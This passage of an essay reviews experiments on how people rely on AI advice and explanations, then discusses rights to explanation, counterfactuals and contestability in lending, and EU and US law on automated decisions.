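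Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people can pick out wrong advice only if the system's mistakes follow some pattern. If the mistakes are random, the best policy is always to follow either one's own judgment or the system's advice, whichever is more accurate on average.

Studies also measure reliance differently. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, because someone who already agreed with it may not have relied on it. Others, such as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), count every decision that matches the advice, so their figures for following advice tend to be higher.

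### Advice without explanations

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then again after seeing the AI system's answer. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier study in which unaided people got at most 62% right on this task, compared with about 87% for a simple model.

Among participants who saw the advice without an explanation, accuracy went from 55.5% to 53.9%. Schemmer and colleagues had deliberately chosen the 16 reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, and anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%. Buijsman presents the result as a case in which a system with 86% accuracy made no difference because people did not follow it. But 86% was the system's general accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show people failing to use advice that was mostly right.

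Participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they switched about 30% of the time if the advice was right and 28% of the time if it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the low 28% figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people who simply prefer their own answers would switch just as rarely. If participants had switched at these rates when 86% of the advice was right, and their mistakes were independent of the system's, their accuracy would have risen to about 65%, a real gain but still far below the system's.

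In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reports an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications, and Dell'Acqua could check these judgments against test results. The recruiters received advice from a system that was 75% accurate, 85% accurate or almost perfect, or no advice at all. Those with advice knew how accurate their system was and practised with it first. The main results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

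| System | Followed the advice | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

(The figures for the groups with advice are estimates that allow for differences between recruiters.)

This experiment is weak evidence that a better system led to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The gap of one percentage point between recruiters using the 75% and 85% systems could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it was still only about 0.2 points and of borderline significance. In Dell'Acqua's tables, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with none, although Ethan Mollick wrote in Big Think that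 they did worse.

The finding about effort is much firmer. Recruiters with the 85% system spent over a third less time on each application than those with the 75% system, and were no more accurate despite getting better advice. Following the system every time would have raised their accuracy by about ten percentage points. Experienced recruiters also relied too little on the system. With the almost perfect system, they gained 11 points, compared with 17 for the others.

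Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a formal model, and a simplified version shows the idea. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Careful work guarantees a correct decision but costs C, while following the advice costs nothing and is right with probability p. Careful work is worthwhile only if:

1 − C > p

If C is 0.2, careful work is worthwhile with the 75% system but not with the 85% system, because 0.80 is more than 0.75 but less than 0.85. The recruiter would then always be right with the worse system and right only 85% of the time with the better one. Real recruiters can't guarantee a correct decision, but they face a similar choice. An explanation that reduced the effort of checking to 0.1 would make careful work worthwhile with both systems. An explanation that merely made the system seem more reliable would discourage checking.

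Over-reliance was more obviously harmful in an experiment that gave business consultants GPT-4. On a task that included misleading data, consultants working alone were right 84% of the time, compared with only 60% to 70% for those using GPT-4, according to Big Think. Buijsman adds that consultants who had been briefly trained to use GPT-4 did worse than those who hadn't.

Most results are less dramatic. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how much scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the system. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers far more experiments and puts the gain at 0.53 and the loss at 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages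 can't predict what will happen in a particular bank or hospital. But they give reason to doubt that a human reviewer will remove a system's mistakes and leave its correct answers alone.

### What explanations add to the advice

In the hotel-review experiment, half the participants also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that most influenced the system. Participants who saw the highlights switched to correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for those who did not. They switched to wrong advice 31% of the time, compared with 28%, a difference that may be due to chance. Their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while the other group's fell slightly. This is a small success for explanations, but the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

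Earlier results were mixed. Schemmer and colleagues list ten comparisons from five studies. Explanations improved reliance in three, made it worse in three and had no effect in four. Telling people how accurate the model is may help more than explanations do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses another hotel-review experiment and finds that this information helped people distinguish good advice from bad more than heat maps did.

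AI advice influences doctors' decisions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated intensive care unit changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Explanations seem to add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Buijsman cites *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) among several studies in which explanations made little or no difference to reliance and performance.

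Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a paragraph written by a language model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

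A second experiment split 100 people into separate groups and gave them puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People without AI got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly better results than the AI's answer alone. When the AI was wrong, people who read a language model's explanation found the right answer only 16% of the time, compared with 38% for people who saw the AI's estimated probability for each option. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and each group had only 20 people.

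In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 320 people. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations significantly changed their accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation, and further analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

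### Explanations that make checking easier

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the American law school admission test. They divided 80 people into four groups and again chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
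| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, and only the group that saw them scored higher than the AI's own 60%. The gain of 24 percentage points is large enough to take seriously, although the groups were small and people still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

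A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything someone needs to check the answer. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the question and notice a step that doesn't follow. Nothing in a student's file proves that the student will pass, so an explanation can sound reasonable whether the prediction is right or wrong. People can check the answers to the visual puzzles, but a paragraph about shapes may be harder to follow than the shapes themselves.

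Other studies support the idea that explanations help when they make checking the AI's answer easier than redoing the task. Buijsman cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) that used explanations designed to make the AI easier to check on a particular task. Over-reliance fell and overall performance improved. Most commercial explanation tools are designed to describe a model rather than to help people check its answers.

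Spatola (2024) tested how people respond when a system becomes less accurate. As Buijsman describes the study, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. Those who had depended on it most did worst overall. This matters for a lender whose system performs well for a year and then has to assess a different kind of applicant.

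Faults in a written explanation can also help people catch mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment with language models in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. The paper also summarises an experiment with 400 people that tested three measures, including a permanent warning and the highlighting of uncertain words. These measures reduced over-reliance in some cases but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

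Loan decisions resemble the student predictions more than the logic questions, because no explanation can let the officer confirm that Anna would repay. An explanation can let her check narrower things, such as whether Anna's starting date matches her payslip or whether a postcode should count at all. Premise 1 requires these checks for bad information and bias, but most of the experiments measured only whether people gave more correct answers overall. An explanation could help the officer find a biased rule while barely changing her overall accuracy.

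An officer may also need only to know which cases deserve her time. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 110 people which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. An AI gave an answer and a confidence score, and participants learned the correct answer after each trial. When the AI was 66% accurate and its confidence scores did not indicate whether it was right, participants were 67% accurate. When its scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, they reached 78%. Participants also reached 78% with an AI that was only 55% accurate but had equally good confidence scores.

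Good confidence scores can therefore help users more than a more accurate system would, and they don't require anyone to understand the system. But Li and Steyvers chose how good the scores would be. A network that has learned the asthma rule might be very confident that an asthmatic patient is at low risk, so a doctor who checked only the uncertain cases would miss that patient.

### Whether the null results count against understanding

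Buijsman argues that we can learn little from the disappointing experiments about what would happen if people understood AI systems, because the explanations tested failed to make the systems less opaque. Most philosophers hold that someone who grasps an explanation of a thing can predict it better. But in several studies, people who saw feature attributions or counterfactuals were no better at predicting what the system would do with new cases.

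This is a reasonable reading of many of the results, especially since some of the methods tested can be unfaithful to the model. Buijsman also argues that people probably make the effort to explain their decisions to one another because doing so leads to better decisions. That is weaker support, because people also give reasons to persuade, and the language models' explanations seem to have persuaded people of wrong answers too.

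The successful experiments don't clearly support Buijsman's reading either. Someone who finds a false step in a language model's argument has checked the answer but may have learned nothing about how the model reached it. Those results support explanations that help people check answers, whether or not the explanations faithfully describe how the system works.

There is also some evidence that people's understanding can improve without changing what they do. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which a language model turned SHAP values into short stories. People's measured understanding of the system tended to improve greatly, but they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions. However, agreement is a poor measure of checking, because someone who began to reject bad advice and accept more good advice could agree with the system as often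 as before.

An experiment could separate the two possibilities if it used a system whose workings the researchers already knew, such as the lender's points formula. Loan officers would judge past applications with known outcomes, and researchers would assign them at random to four groups:

- advice alone, with general training in lending;
- advice and the true points behind it, with the same general training;
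- advice and false points, with the same general training;
- advice and the true points, with equally long training in how the formula works, until the officers can predict its score for new applications.

If the false points helped officers as much as the true ones, the benefit would have to come from something other than their content, such as making officers slow down. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a study of insulin dosing, has already used something like the false points. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the features' contributions and showed clinicians the result without telling them it was faulty.

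The researchers would test how well each officer could predict the system, and record separately how often each one rejected wrong advice and how often each one accepted right advice. If the officers trained on the formula could predict the system well but caught no more mistakes than the first group, Buijsman's defence of understanding would fail for this task. If they caught more mistakes than the first group, and the officers who only saw the true points did not, Buijsman's reading would look right.

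The system's mistakes should include some that the points could reveal, such as a wrong starting date that the officer can compare with a payslip, and some that are bad luck, such as an applicant who lost her job the following year. No explanation can expose the second kind, so an experiment that mixed the two could hide a real benefit of explanations.

The experiment should also last long enough for the officers' habits to change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt to repeated use. It recommends starting the advice at different times for different people and later withdrawing it from some, which shows whether users grow careless or lose skills. Researchers could introduce and withdraw explanations in the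 same way.

If officers who fully understood the formula still missed its mistakes, a lender would have little reason to delay using a system until its staff could understand it. Anna might still have good reason to want an explanation, because she knows things about her own case that the officer doesn't.

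## What people affected by a decision can demand

Anna is more likely than a loan officer to notice a mistake in her file, because she knows when she started her job. Premise 1 requires that a serious decision be open to a check, but not by anyone in particular. Some philosophers argue that the people affected by a decision should be able to check it themselves, and several laws now give them part of what they would need.

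### Why people might have a right to an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people need explanations to look after their own interests, which she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to know how an institution makes decisions so that they can plan, and how it decided about them so that they can object to mistakes and hold someone to account. Huang and Grote discuss one of her cases, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skilled service jobs after he did badly on personality tests, although reports from earlier jobs showed his condition had not affected his work. The case led to a discrimination lawsuit. An applicant who never learns that the test mattered can't plan around it or challenge it.

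The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who govern others must use their power legitimately, and that the community can judge whether they do so only if they can explain their decisions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes Dutch childcare benefit cases in which opaque risk scores contributed to discrimination against families, while officials accepted the results because the "computer said so". Telling each family how to avoid being flagged next time would not have addressed Lazar's concern, because officials would still have been using public power for reasons they could not give.

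Vredenburgh's argument requires an explanation that Anna can use, while Lazar's can be met by an explanation to a court, a parliament or a journalist with expert help. Lazar's argument applies most clearly to public bodies. A lender with many competitors has less power over Anna, unless the lenders all buy their scores from the same agency.

### Whether the demand is reasonable

One objection is that ordinary people can't use these explanations. Grote himself argued in a 2025 paper with Paulo that interpreting them takes statistical training and knowledge of the field. Górski cites tests in which even lawyers did not know how to interpret output from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. This is a good reason not to send applicants feature attributions, but they need no statistics to understand a sentence such as "a favoured postcode would have got you the loan".

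It can be hard to know what to do with an explanation. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have given him a lower risk if he were not vegan. This is reasonable in general, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the model is probably wrong about him. He can use the explanation only if he, or someone helping him, knows all of this.

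Another objection is that institutions rarely explain themselves this fully. A human loan officer, for example, doesn't have to describe everything she thought about when making a decision. Huang and Grote report that Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), among others, argue that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than service industries, public policy or even science.

The comparison helps lenders less than it seems to, because American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a formula made the decision. A scoring system also repeats the same mistake for every applicant, while one loan officer's odd habits affect only the people she sees. But the objection is still a reason not to demand an account of every calculation. Górski points out that nobody expects a judge to describe the firing of her neurons. She has to set out the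 facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them, and she can't simply write that an expert witness decided the matter.

Górski concludes that lenders owe customers a justification of this kind instead of a technical explanation. That would be better than a list of weights, but a lender could argue well for refusing Anna without revealing the postcode bonus. She needs to know both what affected her score and why the lender considers the result acceptable.

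Some critics would replace personal explanations with expert checks, such as an independent body that certifies systems as safe. Huang and Grote object that this gives the individual no role. Expert checks would also miss mistakes that only the individual is likely to notice, since no certifying body would know that Anna's starting date was wrong.

### Advice for next time and grounds for a challenge

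Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that explanations can serve: justification, recourse and contesting. Justification concerns the use of a system for everyone. For recourse, a person affected by a decision needs to know what they can change to get a different one in future. To contest a past decision, they need to show that it may be wrong, so that someone reviews or reverses it.

| | Justification | Recourse | Contesting |
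|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | The lender's use of the system | Anna's next application | Anna's refusal |
| Who has to act | The lender, by showing that the system is reliable and fair | Anna, by changing her circumstances | Anna, by finding a possible error |
| Useful information | Test results and group audits | Two years in the job would have got her the loan | A favoured postcode would have got her the loan |

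Both statements about Anna are true. The first gives her something to work towards, but it assumes the refusal was fair. The second is poor advice, since few people can move house to get a loan, but it gives her grounds for a complaint. Her address may be a proxy for her ethnicity, and the lender would have to justify using it.

One statement can rarely both advise applicants on how to get a different decision and show whether the lender used a prohibited feature. Advice has to concern things that people can change, while prohibited features are mostly things they can't, such as race or age.

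The lender may have good commercial reasons to give Anna only the advice. The postcode statement could lead to a complaint or a lawsuit, while the advice costs the lender nothing. Its search software might also select the job change automatically. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) call it "explanation hacking" when a decision-maker picks explanations that suit its interests. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to challenge a decision using any counterfactual that involves an improper feature, even if a smaller change to another feature would also have reversed the result.

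A lender could not solve the problem by sending every relevant counterfactual, because there can be too many. Huang and Grote describe a candidate who would not get an interview if she were white or if she were a man, but would if she were a white man. Checking every combination of five yes-or-no traits takes 31 counterfactuals, and ten traits take 1,023.

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose which changes to test. Anna could then ask whether a different postcode would change the decision, even if the lender would rather not mention it. The number of questions would need a limit, because the answers can expose private data or let someone copy the model. Sixteen questions would reveal every decision Anna's lender can make. Because questions would be limited, Huang and Grote suggest that case workers help people choose them, and they accept that this would cost money.

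A counterfactual can fail as a guide to recourse because it specifies what would have to be different, but not how to bring that about or what else would change in the process. Huang and Grote cite work by Karimi and colleagues (2021) on this problem. Ben, for example, has low debt and two years in his job but no steady income, so he scores 30. The lender could truthfully tell him that he would have reached 60 with a steady income. But if he changes jobs to get one, he loses the 10 points for time in the job, and the lender refuses him again with a score of 50.

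### What a strange explanation proves

Suppose Anna receives an explanation that makes no sense. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask whether that is enough to overturn her refusal. They hold the lender to its own standards. If the lender's policy is to approve anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying, its decision about Anna could be open to challenge at four levels, from strongest to weakest:

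- Normative contestability: Anna would in fact repay the loan.
- Epistemic contestability: someone with Anna's true details has more than an 80% chance of repaying, but the lender refused her.
- Somewhere contestability: the lender would decide wrongly about someone whose details are close to Anna's.
- Somewhere inaccuracy: the model's estimate is wrong for someone close to Anna, though every decision nearby may still be right.

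Only the first two levels show that the lender was wrong about Anna herself. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can establish the lower two levels when these explanations conflict with a sound rule of thumb. They also give counterexamples showing that such a conflict does not establish the second level.

A decision tree trained on German credit records refused someone who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This looks absurd, since asking for slightly more money should not turn a refusal into an approval. If requests this similar deserve the same answer, the tree must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was correct.

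A conflict with LIME proves even less about whether a decision was wrong. In one constructed case, a person's true chance of repaying rises steadily with a feature, but the model's estimate starts to fall halfway up the feature's range. For someone just above the halfway point, LIME would accurately report that a higher value lowers the estimate, even though the true chance of repaying rises. Yet the model correctly approves everyone near that person.

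Anchors can conflict with beliefs about what should be enough to get a loan. Suppose the anchor is that the lender refuses everyone with a long loan and little in their current account, but experience shows that people with good savings repay long loans. The lender is then probably wrong about people who meet the anchor's conditions but have good savings. If the applicant has good savings, that experience already supports her case, and the anchor adds little. If she doesn't, the lender's mistake concerns other applicants.

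These results are less damaging to explanations than they may appear. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to reverse a decision. A bank that learned of the 38-mark difference should review the case, even though the difference doesn't settle what the decision should be. The proofs also don't cover ethical objections. If Anna objects to her postcode counting at all, she doesn't need to show that the model misjudged her chance of repaying.

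### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should move a lender by its own standards. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains its model 100 times, varying only choices that nobody has a reason to prefer, such as the random numbers that start the training. Of the resulting models, 60 refuse Anna and 40 approve her. If approval is the right decision given her details, 60% of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is right, 40% are wrong. Either way:

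chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

Here that chance is at least 40%. Anna's result therefore depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case. It doesn't prove that she should have got the loan, because the 60 models may be right. The lender would have to choose the models at random, or it could pick ones that happen to agree. Even if the models agreed, the decision could still be wrong, because models trained on the same misleading records may all make the same mistake. For example, every model in the pneumonia project might have learned the asthma rule.

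The simplest ground for contesting a decision is false data. If Anna's payslips prove that her starting date is wrong, the lender can correct the file and run the model again, and she gets the loan. The lender can hardly object that the model might be wrong about the corrected file, because it relied on the same model to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people see the data held about them and test alternative values.

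The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that was not among the system's inputs. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student can produce early drafts. Anna might have large savings, which the lender's form doesn't cover. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, associated with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

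They also offer a proof that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often. As stated, this is true only if the lender treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose every applicant has an 81% chance of repaying and the lender requires more than 80%. It approves everyone and is wrong in 19% of cases. If new evidence divides the applicants into two equal groups with chances of 79% and 83%, the lender refuses the first group and is wrong in 48% of cases, mostly by refusing people who would have repaid. The new evidence still helps the lender by its own standards, because a requirement of 80% means it considers a default much worse than a lost customer.

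The lender has no formula for weighing savings, so somebody has to judge how much they matter. Anna has to make the case, and people who are good at arguing with banks will probably do best at this. Anna will also mention only facts that help her, so the lender has reason to be cautious.

A lender could supply all of this evidence for a network that nobody understands. It would have to show Anna her file, rerun the network with different details, train some alternative models and have someone listen to her. People could reasonably demand this of any system that affects their lives.

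### What the law gives a refused applicant

European and American laws already require some of this, though each covers different decisions.

| Law | When it applies | What the decision subject can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and usually human review and a chance to contest the decision |
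| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and effects, and human review |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision with such effects on a listed high-risk system | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
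| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit, by any method | The specific principal reasons for the refusal |

### The two European court rulings

The GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply only to those based "solely" on automated processing, which could have left a large gap. Many lenders buy a score from an agency and then make the formal decision themselves, so both the agency and the lender could have argued that the law did not apply to them. The EU Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR generally prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

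In February 2025, the Court ruled on what the agency then has to explain. The case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

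This in effect requires the explanation to be faithful, since a plausible story about other applicants would not describe what the agency actually did. It also goes further than some national courts had. Górski describes an Amsterdam appeal court ruling that required a company to disclose only the general weights of its factors, not how they applied to one person. But the Court's suggestion about different data makes explanation hacking possible, because the Court did not specify which changes a company must report. A lender could try to comply by telling Anna about her job and leaving out her postcode.

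Companies can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. They have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Neither ruling bans a system for being unexplainable, but a lender that can't give the required account breaks the law whenever a customer asks for one. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and say the GDPR arguably entitles people to all three of their kinds of evidence. The case is strong for false data, since people already have rights to see and correct the data held about them. It is weaker for disagreement between models, because the regulation does not mention training extra models to test a decision.

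### Credit and the AI Act

For a consumer loan in the EU, the revised Consumer Credit Directive is now the more direct route. National rules under it have applied since 20 November 2026. Anna can ask for an explanation, give her own view and request a review of the decision. She has these rights whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a loan officer signs each refusal.

Górski notes that it is still unclear what explaining the "logic" of an assessment means. It could mean anything from describing the model in general to giving the effect of each feature on one applicant. The directive does not expressly prohibit a model that nobody can explain, but a lender using one would struggle to comply. The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". A postcode doesn't fit easily into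 that description, so Anna might have a legal objection to the bonus itself.

Article 86 of the AI Act matters more for people such as job candidates and benefit claimants. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring. It is broader than the GDPR in that it also covers systems that advise a human decision-maker, but it is limited to the uses listed in Annex III. Medical devices fall under a different annex, so most patients whose X-rays a neural network has analysed could not rely on it.

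It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 takes effect. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amended *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to apply already. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An employer could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that a rejected candidate has no right to an explanation before then.

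Even if that argument fails, the employer may have little to tell the candidate. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of duties: the supplier must document the system, the supplier must give its users instructions for interpreting the output, and those users must explain decisions to the people affected. The supplier's duties are among those postponed, so an employer might have to explain a system that its supplier does not yet have to document.

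Sovrano and colleagues also rate explanation methods against the Act, though they warn that their ratings do not prove compliance. They give SHAP full marks for including only features that influence the output. That seems too generous, because SHAP gave Ben's postcode a negative value even though moving would not have changed his score. Like the other European rules, Article 86 does not ban systems whose users can't explain them.

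### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law comes closest to the House of Lords Committee's rule, though only for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

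The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose which reasons to give an applicant. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. At Anna's lender, the average applicant gets 15 points for income, 10 for debt, 5 for time in the job and 5 from the postcode bonus. Anna is above average on the first two and 5 points below on each of the others. Her notice should name both her short time in the job and her postcode, because the commentary does not allow a lender to leave out a principal reason.

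This would help Anna contest the refusal more than it would help her plan. She would learn that her postcode had counted against her, which a lender offering only advice could have withheld. But the lender need not explain how a factor affected the result, so the notice might just list "length of employment" and "place of residence", without showing that changing either one would have been enough for approval. If the refusal relied on a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her get a copy and dispute any errors.

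In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Guidance like this is easy to change, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so a lender that can't identify its reasons would be breaking the law with or without the circular.

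Lenders can usually produce reasons for an opaque model's decisions by running a tool such as SHAP and listing the features with the most negative values. Showing that those reasons are accurate is much harder. The requirement to give reasons would keep an opaque model out of use only if regulators also made lenders show that the reasons were accurate.

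## Whether deployment should wait

The laws on explaining decisions rarely ban opaque systems outright, so organisations often have to decide whether to wait. According to premise 4, they should wait, because no other safeguard is good enough while explanations are missing. Critics have proposed several substitutes for explanations, and how good a substitute needs to be depends partly on what people lose if deployment is delayed.

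### Mistakes that reach everyone

The first argument for waiting is that a single mistake can affect many people. Suppose a loan officer sees 500 applicants a year and wrongly refuses five of them, or 1%, because of an odd habit. A network with a flaw that causes the same error rate would wrongly refuse 10,000 out of a million applicants, and it may be years before anyone notices, as with the first Epic sepsis model.

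Shared systems also take away second chances. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 0.8% of good applicants. If they all buy the same network, all three refuse 20%.

Some people would hold back even a system that tests well. The Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* objects to a breast cancer system that performed as well as pairs of trained doctors, because nobody could readily explain the patterns it used.

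Another argument for waiting is that it would give developers a strong reason to improve explanations, because they could not sell opaque systems until explanations improved. A bank that already earns money from such a system has little reason to pay for research into explaining it.

Scale also has advantages. Once researchers had found the bias in the algorithm that predicted health costs, its manufacturer could reduce that bias for every patient by changing what the algorithm predicted, which is easier than retraining thousands of people. An organisation can also limit the damage by starting with one branch or hospital, which doesn't require an explanation of the system's decisions.

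The argument from incentives is weaker than it looks, because pressure to explain can lead developers to produce explanations only to satisfy the regulator, such as a list of reasons taken from SHAP. A ban would help only if regulators could tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. The ban might also last a very long time, because some explanations, such as the written reasoning of language models, are becoming less reliable.

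### Medicines that nobody fully understands

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine already depends on treatments nobody can explain. Buijsman (2023) recounts his examples in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually proved them wrong.

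London concludes that developers should show that a medical system works, whether or not they can explain it. On this view, insisting on simpler models may be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. A tool can't help patients if doctors ignore it, but a trial that gives doctors the tool would show whether that happens.

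Buijsman objected in 2023 that a drug is a treatment, while a diagnostic system makes or guides a decision. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it helped patients with similar symptoms. By that standard, though, a radiologist can also give a reason for using an opaque system if radiologists who used it in a trial found more cancers. She can't tell a patient why the system flagged the patient's scan.

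A more important difference from aspirin is that software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. This update was an improvement, but the next one may not be. If a trial takes several years, hospitals may have replaced the version it tested by the time it ends.

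### Whether people are just as opaque

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may refuse Anna on a hunch and think of a respectable reason afterwards. If the lender accepts that reason without knowing how the officer actually decided, it seems unfair to hold a network to a higher standard.

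Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that people may be just as opaque, but in a safer way. Their hidden thought processes evolved slowly and are much the same from one person to the next, so others know roughly which mistakes to expect. AI systems vary widely and change quickly, and they may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. No radiologist, for example, would diagnose pneumonia from a metal token in the corner of the picture, as the X-ray networks did.

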